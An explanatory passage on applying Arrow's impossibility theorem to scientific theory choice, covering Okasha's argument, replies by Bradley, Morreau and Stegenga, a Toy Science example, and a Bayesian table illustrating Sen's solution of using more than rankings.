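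Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, points out that Kuhn's problem was having too many acceptable algorithms for choosing between theories, whereas Arrow's theorem raises the possibility that there are none. If each criterion ranks the available theories, an algorithm that combines the rankings is formally the same as a social welfare function. Weak Pareto requires the algorithm to prefer a theory that is better on every criterion, which no scientist would dispute. Non-Dictatorship requires that no single criterion always prevails. If Arrow's other conditions also apply to theory choice, no algorithm can satisfy them all. Okasha considers this a greater threat to the rationality of science than Kuhn's view. Bradley (2013), in *Rational theory choice*, replies that a more nuanced account of what rationality requires of scientists avoids the threat and vindicates Kuhn.

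Unrestricted Domain fits this case least well. With five criteria and three theories, it would require an algorithm to handle 371,293 profiles. In *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, Morreau (2013) uses a simple model, Toy Science, to argue that the condition is inappropriate. His reply resembles Hurley's. New observations can change a theory's accuracy but not its simplicity.

For example, suppose simplicity always ranks three theories in the order x, y, z, while accuracy may rank them in any way. A rule could always put x first and rank y and z by accuracy, using simplicity to break a tie. This rule always gives an ordering and satisfies Weak Pareto and Independence, and neither criterion is a dictator. But it is a bad way to do science, because x stays first however poorly it fits the evidence. Avoiding Arrow's theorem is therefore only a first step towards a good algorithm. Morreau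 adds that some related theorems require only a "rich" domain, and Toy Science has such domains, so a similar impossibility result may still apply.

Okasha prefers Sen's solution, which is to use more information than rankings. Bayesians, for example, multiply a theory's prior probability (how likely it was before the evidence) by how probable the theory makes the evidence.

| | Prior probability | Probability of the evidence | Product |
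|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Theory 2 | 60% | 10% | 6% |

Theory 1 has the higher product. If theory 1 had made the evidence only 20% probable, its product would have been 4%, which is lower than theory 2's, but each criterion would still have ranked the two theories in the same way. A rule that used only rankings would therefore give the same result in both cases.

This works because both criteria are probabilities. Simplicity and scope have no such common scale, and Stegenga, in a reply also called *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, doubts that Sen's solution carries over to science. *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading* (Boyer Kassem 2026) uses grades to address the problem. Grades need less precise measurement than probabilities, but scientists would still have to decide whether "good" for simplicity is worth as much as "good" for accuracy. The same question arises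 when comparing grades from different voters.
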